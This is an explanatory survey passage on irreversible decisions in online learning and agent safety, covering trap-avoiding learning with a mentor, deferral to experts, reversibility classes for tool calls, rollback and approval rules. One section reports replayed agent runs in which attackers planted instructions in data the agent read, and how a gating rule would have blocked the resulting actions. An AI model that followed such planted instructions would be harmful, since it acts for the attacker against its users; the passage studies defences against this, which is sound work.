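An agent that faces a switching cost can still change course. Some decisions are final, and then the size of the possible loss matters. Someone who sells a house a month too early loses some money, but a surgical robot that cuts the wrong artery can't make up for it by operating well afterwards. Competitive analysis works well for decisions like the sale, but when one decision can ruin everything that follows, it gives either no guarantee or one that few people would accept. The most promising remedy so far is to let the agent ask for help.

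### Final decisions with a limited loss

Suppose a seller has one item and receives a series of offers, each between m and M. The seller must accept or reject each offer immediately, and gets at least m for an item that is still unsold at the end. The seller knows m and M but has no probabilities. The best deterministic rule is to accept the first offer that reaches the reservation price √(Mm):

- If some offer reaches √(Mm), the seller gets at least that much and the optimum is at most M, so the ratio is at most √(M/m).
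- If no offer reaches it, the optimum is below √(Mm) and the seller gets at least m, so the ratio is again at most √(M/m).

No deterministic rule has a lower ratio, because the adversary can open with an offer of √(Mm). The adversary then offers M if the seller accepts, or only m from then on if the seller refuses. With offers between 1 and 100, the reservation price and the ratio are both 10.

A seller who can sell in parts, such as a currency trader, can do much better. Ran El-Yaniv, Amos Fiat, Richard Karp and Gordon Turpin worked out the best rule for this problem, known as one-way trading. The trader sells only when the price reaches a new high p, and then sells just enough to have p/c in total if the price drops to m and stays there. When the high rises by a small amount dp, the trader must therefore gain dp/c. Selling a further share ds at p instead of m gains (p − m) × ds, so

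ds = dp / (c × (p − m))

Selling starts at p = cm, since below that price the floor m already guarantees p/c. The trader must not run out before the price reaches M, which gives

c = ln((M/m − 1)/(c − 1))

For prices between 1 and 100, c is about 3.63. The trader has sold 34% by the time the price reaches 10 and 81% by the time it reaches 50. The trader ends up with 2.76 if the price peaks at 10 and then collapses to 1, and with 27.6 if it climbs to 100.

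Both ratios depend on the lowest possible price. If it is 0.01 instead of 1, the reservation-price rule has a ratio of 100, and selling in parts has a ratio of about 7.4. If the price can fall to zero, neither ratio is finite.

The secretary problem assumes a random order instead of a price range. An employer interviews n candidates, must hire or reject each one on the spot, and wants only the best. The best rule for large n is to reject the first n/e candidates, about 37% of them, and then hire the first who is better than everyone before. Suppose the employer rejects the first r candidates and the best one comes later, in position i. The employer hires that person exactly when the best of the previous i − 1 candidates was among the first r, which has probability r/(i − 1). Averaged over all positions, the chance of success is about (r/n) × ln(n/r), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when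 r = n/e. If an adversary chose the order of 100 candidates, no rule could guarantee more than a 1% chance of hiring the best. The employer can tolerate a 63% failure rate here because hiring the second-best candidate is not a disaster.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called Heaven or Hell to show how a single choice can make any learner fail. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

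Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, over T steps. A deterministic agent may get nothing when the optimum is T, so it has no finite competitive ratio. An agent that tosses a coin gets T/2 on average, which makes it 2-competitive against an oblivious adversary. But it has a 50% chance of permanent ruin, even though its ratio is about the same as that of the skier's break-even rule.

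If we state the same problem in terms of costs, with 0 per step in Heaven and 1 per step in Hell, the coin toss has an average cost of T/2 and the optimum has a cost of 0, so no finite ratio exists. Only the position of zero has changed, so the agent's choice is exactly as dangerous as before.

The difficulty is clearer if we add a safe third action that gives a reward of 0.4 per step forever. Its ratio is 2.5, so the coin toss still looks better. Expected reward also favours the coin toss, at 0.5 per step. A Bayesian could reply that anyone who prefers the safe action should assign Hell a lower reward. With Hell at −1, the coin toss is worth 0 on average and the safe action wins. This seems right, but someone must then put a number on ruin, and the choice of action depends on that number.

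With only the two original actions, regret against the better one is T/2 on average for the coin toss, whether the numbers are rewards or costs. So regret does reflect the danger if the comparator starts where the agent started. But no agent can guarantee less, because it learns nothing until it has already chosen.

### How regret can overlook a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the horizon. In Kosoy's example, an agent earns 1 in every round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions, and no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both.

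Many published regret bounds avoid this problem. Some researchers assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or compare the agent with an optimal policy that starts each episode from the agent's current state. This last comparison leaves most of the loss from a trap out of the regret. Suppose an episode lasts 100 rounds and the agent takes the fatal action at the start of the first one. It loses about 100 in that episode. In every later episode, the optimal policy starts in the same dead state and also earns nothing, so regret is still about 100 after a million rounds, even though the agent has lost almost a million.

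Regret has the same flaw when it compares actions one step at a time in the states the agent reaches. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because every action available there is equally good.

Training an agent to do well by such a measure can be dangerous. Kosoy notes that, for general enough classes of environments, algorithms with sublinear regret of this sort eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If one of two actions is fatal, an agent that picks between them at random in 1% of rounds has a 0.5% chance of taking the fatal one in each round, and a 99.3% chance of taking it within 1,000 rounds.

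The comparator must therefore start where the agent started and be evaluated on the outcomes of its own choices, as in policy regret. But then low regret is impossible unless the agent can learn about traps without entering them.

### Why a mentor is a reasonable comparator

People usually learn to avoid fatal mistakes by asking or watching others, as trainee surgeons do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) propose letting artificial agents ask a mentor for help and comparing their performance with the mentor's. Many high-stakes systems could have a mentor, for example a doctor who oversees AI doctors or a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking one question of someone who knows the answer.

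The mentor is also an attainable standard. An agent that always asks does as well as the mentor, but no agent can always match the best choices made with knowledge of the future. Nobody has to supply a probability model of the world or compute an optimal policy. Kosoy adds that, for any task a person can accomplish, the knowledge needed to avoid the traps already exists. That knowledge is often too complex or intuitive to write down, but a person can still show the agent what to do. The remaining problem is to match the mentor while asking only occasionally.

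Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper measures success by the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent's action in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance is then a product:

chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the goal is for it to approach zero as T grows, which is far stricter than requiring sublinear regret. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds. The agent's average shortfall is 0.001 per round, but its chance of staying safe in all 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to reduce the risk to about 0.00001 per round.

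The agent never observes these probabilities. In practice people see only whether a catastrophe has happened, so the agent's only feedback is what the mentor does when asked.

### Local generalization and why it is not enough

To ask only occasionally, the agent must apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do so when the situations are similar, and call this local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′

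|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The left side is how much safety changes when the agent does in x what the mentor would have done in x′. In an example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the second like the first adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a description that recorded only size, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart.

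The 2024 paper proves that even this assumption is not enough in general. For any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a large number f of equal sections and draws each round's situation at random from the interval. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked for help.

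For example, let L be 1 and suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, with 10,000 sections. The agent asks no questions in at least nine tenths of the sections, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each error carries an average risk of 0.000025, but together the errors leave the agent with a survival chance of about 0.001%.

### An algorithm that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

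The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of the class's complexity is its Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best predictor when some policy in the class is always right. Another is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers.

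Rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than θ" have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing sizes ever closer to the unknown threshold. For classes like this, the theorem requires a smoothed adversary, one that can't concentrate its choices too heavily on particular situations.

The 2024 algorithm combines Hedge with a test of familiarity. For two possible actions, it works roughly as follows:

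1. In a small random fraction of rounds, ask the mentor and update Hedge's weights. Hedge's options are the policies the mentor might be following, with a finite set standing in for the whole class.
2. In every other round, let Hedge pick a policy and see which action it recommends.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which a familiarity question led the mentor to take that same action. If it is close enough, take the action. If not, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.

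Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the familiarity test limits the danger of each one. Suppose the situation is a single number between 0 and 1, there are a million rounds, and L and all constants and logarithmic factors equal 1. The agent asks at random in 10% of rounds, which limits it to about 100 wrong actions. It also asks whenever the nearest suitable precedent is more than 0.0001 away, which adds about 10,000 questions. Each wrong action adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so the agent's total risk is at most about one percentage point higher than the mentor's.

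When n numbers describe each situation, the extra risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the one-dimensional example, a billion rounds would bring the extra risk down to about 0.1%, and the agent would ask questions in about 3% of rounds, or about 32 million in total. A longer run is safer because the designer sets the threshold for the whole horizon in advance, and a longer run allows more questions in total.

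Unlike the agent in ordinary regret bounds, this agent does not see its own payoffs but has a mentor. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that class when mistakes may be catastrophic, as long as it can ask for help and generalize locally.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 guarantee has two gaps. It covers safety but not usefulness, and it compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the situations the agent reached. An agent could therefore steer into a region where even the mentor would be in danger, and the comparison would not penalize the agent for going there.

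The 2025 paper closes both gaps for Markov decision processes, in which the next state of the world depends on the current state and the agent's action. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now

E[Σ reward of the mentor in the mentor's own states] − E[Σ reward of the agent in the agent's own states]

with both starting from the same place. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

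The proof converts one learning problem into another three times, starting with an ordinary learner that sees the right answer after every round. The first conversion lets the learner work with answers to only k randomly chosen rounds out of T, but multiplies its bound for k rounds by T/k. The second adds the familiarity test, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe.

The third step needs no change to the algorithm. Suppose the probability that the agent's actions ever send the world somewhere the mentor's would not is at most δ over the whole run. Then at any step, the chance that the agent is in a worse state than the mentor would be is at most δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this reduces the expected reward by at most δ per step, or δT over T steps. For a million steps and δ = 1%, the agent loses at most about 10,000 units of expected reward. The familiarity test makes δ shrink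 as T grows, so regret is sublinear.

This appears to be the first sublinear regret bound for environments with both traps and infinitely many states. But ignoring logarithmic factors, regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is barely sublinear when n is large. The next table sets every constant to 1.

| Numbers describing a state | Average regret falls as | Extra steps needed to halve it | Steps with a question, out of the first million |
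|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | 3% |
| 3 | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many | 18% |
| 10 | T^(−1/22) | about 4.2 million times as many | 53% |

This slow rate seems to come from the dimension of the space rather than from irreversibility. The number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and an agent that starts with no knowledge has to ask about each region it enters. Plaut and colleagues note that Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments where the agent can recover from every error.

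### Doing better than the mentor

Matching a mentor is a modest achievement if the mentor is mediocre. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, which predates both papers, aims for the optimal policy instead. The agent can hand over any decision to an advisor, who must never take an action that leads into a trap and must, in every state, have at least a small probability ε of taking an optimal action.

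The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and drops those that become too improbable. From time to time it draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take the same action in this state. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

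This method works even if the advisor chooses at random among safe actions, because the agent only needs the advisor to learn which actions are safe. It learns which are best from its own experience. If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its regret is of order H^(3/4) and it delegates to the advisor about H^(1/4) times. For H = 10,000, that means regret of order 1,000 and about 10 delegations.

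The constants in the regret bound, however, are enormous. The bound contains the factor N^(3/2), along with terms for the number of actions and for ε. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who acts optimally 10% of the time, it guarantees nothing until H exceeds about 28 million, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The proof also requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that real agents hardly ever see exactly the same state twice, and that with finitely many states an agent could eventually ask about every one.

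Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, which can include every model that a computer could in principle approximate, and keeps a probability for each. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

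Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A familiar action earns 0.6 per step in all of them. A new action earns 1 per step in the first two and nothing in the third. An ordinary Bayesian would take the new action, which earns 0.9 on average. With β at 0.95, the agent has to include the third model because the first two total only 90%. The new action's worst case is then 0, so the agent keeps to the familiar one. With β at 0.85, the agent can leave out the third model, so it takes the new action despite a 10% chance of earning nothing.

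Such an agent would never try anything new by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's prospects eventually become at least as good as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Their most distinctive result is that, for any event in a suitable class, a designer can set β so high that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it, which is valuable because nobody can list every possible disaster.

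The theorem about precedent covers welcome events as well as disasters, so the mentor may also have to be the first to do anything usefully new. The performance guarantee has the same weakness as episodic regret, since it compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's present situation onwards. Only the theorem about precedent protects against traps. In general, the agent can't be run, because nobody can compute its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will keep these properties, but they do not prove it.

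### Mentors who make mistakes

A guarantee relative to a mentor is only as good as the mentor. If a mentor is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds, they have only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and an agent with no regret at all may do no better. Plaut and colleagues accept this, but reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the application. Their bound also limits how quickly the agent becomes unsafe when the mentor is imperfect.

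Kosoy's method is more fragile because it assumes that anything the advisor might do is safe. If the advisor would take a fatal action even once in a million rounds, that assumption fails, and the agent may come to treat the action as acceptable and take it whenever it looks rewarding.

Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. If the sequence is complicated enough, the same mentor might be quite unlikely to stumble into it when acting alone. This favours asking the mentor "what would you do here?" over asking "is my plan safe?".

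But a mentor may not know what to do in a situation the agent has created. A critic of Kosoy's research programme gave the example of an AI that is partway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to someone who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy suggested that the advisor and the AI could both write their reasoning in a shared diary. An advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so an AI that imitates the advisor would not do so either. The idea is appealing, but Kosoy offered it without formal analysis, and it assumes the explanations are honest and the advisor can follow them.

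### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

The familiarity test requires the agent to measure correctly how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant precedent. The agent doesn't have to know L or have explicit access to the description of situations for which local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues consider measuring this distance easier than constructing a good description, but they acknowledge that it amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which remains a major open problem.

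File commands pose the same problem here as they did for controllers that stay close to a trusted baseline. A useful measure of distance would have to put a harmless command far from a destructive one that looks almost the same, and the designer would need to understand the danger well enough to separate them. The assumption is more plausible for X-ray spots or road conditions, where small measured differences usually have small effects.

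High dimension is the more obvious objection, since a realistic description of an agent's situation may contain far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. Real situations also tend to fill only a small part of the space, which might help, although the theorem does not use this. Removing local generalization without replacing it would not work, because any departure from the mentor's action could then be fatal. The agent would have to make no mistakes at all, which the 2024 paper proves is impossible even for simple policy classes and smoothed adversaries.

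### Experts with a queue

The theorems assume that the mentor answers at once, however often the agent asks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) studies what happens when experts have limited time. A language model answers each query and attaches a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the query to a queue for expert review, and it incurs a penalty for every wrong answer, every review and every round a query waits.

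The best policy sends a query to the experts when the model's accuracy at its confidence level for that query is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and an expert has a 35% chance of completing a review in each round. With these values, the formula of Saketos and colleagues gives a threshold of at most about 69%, so the best policy accepts an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong even when an expert is idle.

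That is sensible when the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the penalty for a review. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1,000, the threshold for an empty queue can rise to 99.97%. But then the system sends almost everything to the experts, and the eight-query queue soon fills up. Once it is full, the system has to accept the model's answer whatever the stakes. The analysis also assumes that experts are always right and that every wrong answer has the same fixed penalty, so it does not describe catastrophes.

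The system learns whether the model was right only after an expert reviews the query. If it relies on the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers can make it stop asking, and it may never correct the error. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues avoids this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy, so it asks more when it has little evidence. With K confidence levels, its regret against the best policy is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

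Experiments with two small Qwen models show why the system should not assume that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On medical exam questions, when all 20 sampled answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm on these questions.

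These results are a serious problem for an agent that must ask for help in every unfamiliar situation. In the ten-dimensional example, the agent asks in about 53% of its first million steps, while an expert like the one in these experiments can answer in only 35%. Defenders can reply that questions become rarer, so operators could begin with slow or few agents and expand as the need for help declines. Where waiting is harmless, a long queue only delays the work, but a fast-moving vehicle cannot wait for an answer. It needs an action that is safe without the mentor, such as pulling over, and someone has to establish beforehand that the action is safe.

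## What these guarantees can specify for autonomous AI agents

The skier, the seller and the data centre each have a short list of options with assigned costs. An AI agent built on a language model can run any command it can write, and many of its possible mistakes have no agreed cost. A proved bound usually needs known actions, measurable costs, a defined comparator and a fixed decision rule. Language-model agents meet these conditions only in part, so most of the available proofs cover a simple rule wrapped around the model, not the model's own decisions.

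### How agents fare on the four conditions

A list of an agent's tools does not identify every action it can take, because a single command-line tool can do anything from listing a folder to wiping a disk. Narrower tools can also have hidden effects. *Can You Undo It?* warns that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, may call a function that changes something.

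Some costs, such as fees and tokens, are easy to measure, though often only after the agent has committed to them. The quality of an essay or a code review is harder to measure because someone has to judge it, and the judge is often another model that also makes errors. The comparator can also be hard to determine. Researchers can compute the best route through a small network, but nobody knows the best way to rewrite a large program.

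Whether a model meets the condition of a fixed decision rule is less clear-cut. A model with fixed weights is, strictly speaking, a fixed rule, since it turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. But its choices depend on a problem's wording as well as its structure, so good performance under one description may not carry over to another. In *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), for example, agents receive 60 tasks one at a time, drawn from eight types, and may create at most three reusable tools. A tool earns a point for the current task and for every later task of the same type. Three of the types make up about 85% of the tasks, so an agent does better to wait until a type recurs before creating a tool for it.

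Wang and Xu presented the same 24 sequences in four ways, from choosing coloured balls to writing working scripts. The table shows the share of each model's commitments that it made the first time it saw a type.

| Model | Coloured balls | Maths problems, no code | Code required but not checked | Working scripts required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
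| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

Opus 4.8 waits before committing when a task involves coloured balls but almost never waits when it involves scripts, even though the best policy is the same for both. Training a smaller open model cut its hasty commitments from 74% to 6% with coloured balls but brought no improvement with scripts.

Few published works apply competitive analysis to an agent's own decisions, and this benchmark seems to come closest. Wang and Xu score each model by a "competitive ratio", its total points divided by the most that anyone could have earned with hindsight, but they draw the sequences at random, so they don't measure the worst case. As with paging, a worst-case ratio would barely separate a sensible policy from a careless one. If an agent sensibly waits for a repeat before committing, an adversary can show it three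 types twice each and then a fourth type 54 times. The agent earns 3 points when 58 were possible, 19.3 times as many. An agent that carelessly commits at first sight earns, at worst, 3 points when 59 were possible, 19.7 times as many.

### Guarantees for the rule around the model

Researchers can prove much more about a rule that treats the model as a black box. The scheduler of Chen and colleagues uses the lengths of responses and ignores their content. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) concerns a rule that chooses among K steering policies, which are ways of adjusting a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The leading term of the rule's regret is of order √(KV), where V is the sum of the squared errors in advance hints about how well each policy will do, with more weight on longer tasks. With perfect hints, this term would be zero.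 The theorem does not establish whether any of the K policies writes good code.

The exact form of such a guarantee matters when an agent has a budget. The router of Li and Li can exceed its budget, in expectation, by an amount of the same order as its regret. That guarantee does not help an operator whose system stops when the money runs out. Suppose $10 remains for 20 tasks, and each call costs $0.20, except that one in 50 costs $10. Expected spending is about $8, which is within the budget, but there is about a 32% chance that an expensive call ends the run before the last task.

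*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) addresses this case by putting a cautious upper limit on the cost of each call before making the call. The limit comes from coarse records of earlier calls. With three bits per call, for instance, the router knows only which of eight ranges the response length fell into. The guarantee is conditional, and a bound that covers the whole system remains future work.

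A different kind of wrapper stops runs that are likely to fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activity in the first few rounds and places a gate after each of them. Each gate will stop some runs that would have succeeded, and the losses add up: five gates that each let through 98% of the remaining successes preserve only about 90% of them overall. The method therefore limits the total loss across all gates and certifies the result on independent data. The certificate requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it holds only if later runs come from the same source as the test runs, so it is a weaker guarantee than a bound for every sequence.

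At least one decision in running agents is almost exactly like ski rental. While an agent waits for a tool to finish, its stored intermediate results occupy scarce GPU memory. The operator can keep them there, which leaves less memory for other agents, or move them out and reload them later. *TripleKV* (2026) describes three existing systems: one always keeps the data in place, one removes it and reloads it on demand, and one reloads it shortly before the agent's predicted return. A break-even rule would keep the data until the cost of the occupied memory equalled the cost of reloading, and its total cost would never exceed about twice the optimum. This bound assumes that the cost of waiting accrues at a constant rate, but the actual rate depends on how many other agents need the memory.

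### Measuring agents against a true optimum

Where no proof covers the agent itself, researchers can still measure how far it falls short of the best answer. In *AlgoWorlds*, Xu, Wang and Meng (2026) built 240 test environments from ten kinds of optimization problem, such as assigning jobs to vehicles or choosing a route through a transit network. The agent can learn about the problem only through information tools, each call uses part of a limited budget, and the agent submits one final decision. They accepted a problem only if two independently written solvers agreed on the unique best answer.

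None of the seven models tested found the optimum in more than 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at 38.6%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.2%, although their decisions satisfied all the constraints at least 96% of the time. Lack of information explains little of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol gathered enough to determine the best answer in about 90% of its runs, but found it in only 41.6% of those runs. In one transit problem, it had all the data it needed but chose a route whose total cost was 63.3% above the minimum.

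This matters for competitive analysis because the theory mostly measures how much an algorithm loses by not knowing the future, and usually places no limit on how much it can compute. In AlgoWorlds, the agent can obtain everything it needs within its budget, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from poor use of what it already knows. A bound for an ideal decision-maker who lacks only foresight would not include this loss.

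Exact optimality is a strict test, since a route 1% worse than the best counts as a failure. The results also vary widely by problem. Four models solved every case of one family, in which the agent buys a set of tickets that covers each requirement exactly once, but no model solved more than 1.4% of the transit problems. Xu and colleagues add that access to a code environment or a solver might improve the results. If an agent handed the problem to an exact solver, the solver's guarantee would apply, but only if the agent had described the problem correctly.

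*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) trains a search program to find the network traffic on which a language model's plan falls furthest below an optimal solver's, rather than sampling typical traffic. The operator first defines which traffic patterns are plausible. The worst-case gap is at least as large as any gap the search finds. A search that finds nothing proves little, since simple versions of the method often get stuck on mild failures.

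### What is known about undoing an agent's actions

Whether a ratio or a hard rule suits an action depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it. The five classes in *Can You Undo It?* are the most detailed attempt to record whether an action is reversible.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
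| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Switching costs in the earlier sense belong to R1 and R2, and irrevocable commitments belong to R4. The November 2026 registry applies these labels to 536 tools, of which 62% are R0 and 21% are R4. Any tool the classifier does not recognize counts as R4. These percentages are shares of tools rather than calls, which helps explain why only 0.8% of the actual tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible.

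The paper also replays 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to determine where a rule based on these classes would have paused for approval. Attackers had planted instructions in some of the data the agent read. In 29 runs where an attack succeeded and the responsible action was identifiable, the rule would have stopped that action in all 29. A simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the new rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler one.

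All 11 additional catches come from one modelling choice. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because the request itself can carry information out. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the score falls back to 18. Both rules also interrupt often, which the small increase in approvals does not show. The new rule interrupts about 1.6 times per run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption. The labels are also uncertain. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with the registry on only 75.

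A reversible action can also become irreversible. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy worked perfectly until a colleague had edited the same file, after which it erased the colleague's work. A merging procedure removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for someone else to decide. Models of switching costs usually assume that the cost of reversing a decision stays constant, but for an agent working alongside people, it can rise as others build on the agent's mistake.

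*Revisable by Design* examines what an agent should do when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions and can't be compensated for, no planner can satisfy them in full. If it can be compensated for, the agent can't avoid the cost of doing so once it has acted. Under the paper's assumptions, the best response is to go back to just before the earliest conflicting action and keep everything done up to then. For example, if an agent books an indoor dinner as the ninth step of planning an event and the user then asks for a barbecue, the agent would keep the first eight steps. The proof assumes that going back further never costs less, and that each action's compatibility with the new instructions can be judged separately.

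The experiments come close to a competitive comparison because one baseline is an agent that received the revision at the start. In simulated scenarios, that agent needed 18.0 steps on average and the proposed method needed 27.6, a measured ratio of about 1.5. The agent's work also scored higher, at 3.79 out of 5 compared with 3.07. Restarting from scratch scored 3.17 but discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps as the proposed method. Restarting still used fewer tokens, about 117,000 per run compared with about 137,000 for the proposed method, including those for checking and scoring.

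A stricter approach is to refuse any action with no known way to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed tool call, using relations written by a person. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. On simulated customer-service tasks, this gate raised average reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. A small model's reward on airline tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but the largest Qwen model's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the same tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues note that reward does not measure prevented harm, so these figures show part of the gate's downside but not how much damage it avoids.

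An agent can undo its mistakes if engineers can save the whole environment. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stores a checkpoint before every action. When a run goes wrong, it returns to the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, and it keeps notes on what the failed attempt revealed. Average success rates rose by up to 6.57 percentage points. In the theory's terms, a checkpoint turns a trap into a bad state that the agent can learn from and leave. This works in a test environment or a virtual machine, but it can't undo effects on the outside world, such as an email that someone has read.

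Rollback tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost after stored information had gone bad. The count is an estimate from a selected set of works, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for rollback and related topics, so it probably does not understate the share by much. The missing costs may be a bigger problem for anyone writing a guarantee, because the skier's rule needs the price b, and nobody has measured the cost of undoing most agent actions.

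### A specification with three clauses

Suppose a company plans to give an agent 10,000 tasks. The agent needs a data service that charges a monthly fee, or 12 monthly fees for a contract that covers the service for as long as the company needs it. Eight language models are available to answer each task. The agent can also delete files, some of which have no backup. A reasonable specification would treat these three decisions differently:

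1. **The contract.** Pay monthly for 11 months, and sign the contract at the start of month 12 if the company still needs the service. The total never exceeds 23/12, or about 1.92, times the cheapest possible cost.
2. **The choice of model.** Score every answer between 0 (good) and 1 (useless), and let Hedge choose the model. The expected regret against the best single model is at most √((10,000/2) ln 8), or about 102, which is roughly 0.01 per task.
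3. **Deletions.** Never delete a file without a verified backup unless a person has approved that deletion.

The first clause is ordinary ski rental, and its guarantee holds as long as the price and the service stay the same. The second clause relies on Hedge, which requires a score for all eight models on every task, so the company must run and score 80,000 answers. If it scores only the answer it uses, it can use a standard algorithm called EXP3, which has a bound of √(2 × 10,000 × 8 × ln 8), or about 577. The company also can't get scores for all eight models on tasks that change the world, such as emailing a customer.

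The third clause has no ratio and no allowance for regret, because small risks add up. If each action has a 0.00001 chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one such loss over 10,000 actions is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require a risk of about one in ten million per action, and the company would need about 30 million trials without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. The same calculation applies to human approval. If the agent proposes 100 harmful deletions and the reviewer wrongly approves one in a thousand, the chance of a loss is again about 9.5%. The reviewer therefore helps most when harmful requests are rare, and a verified backup is better still.

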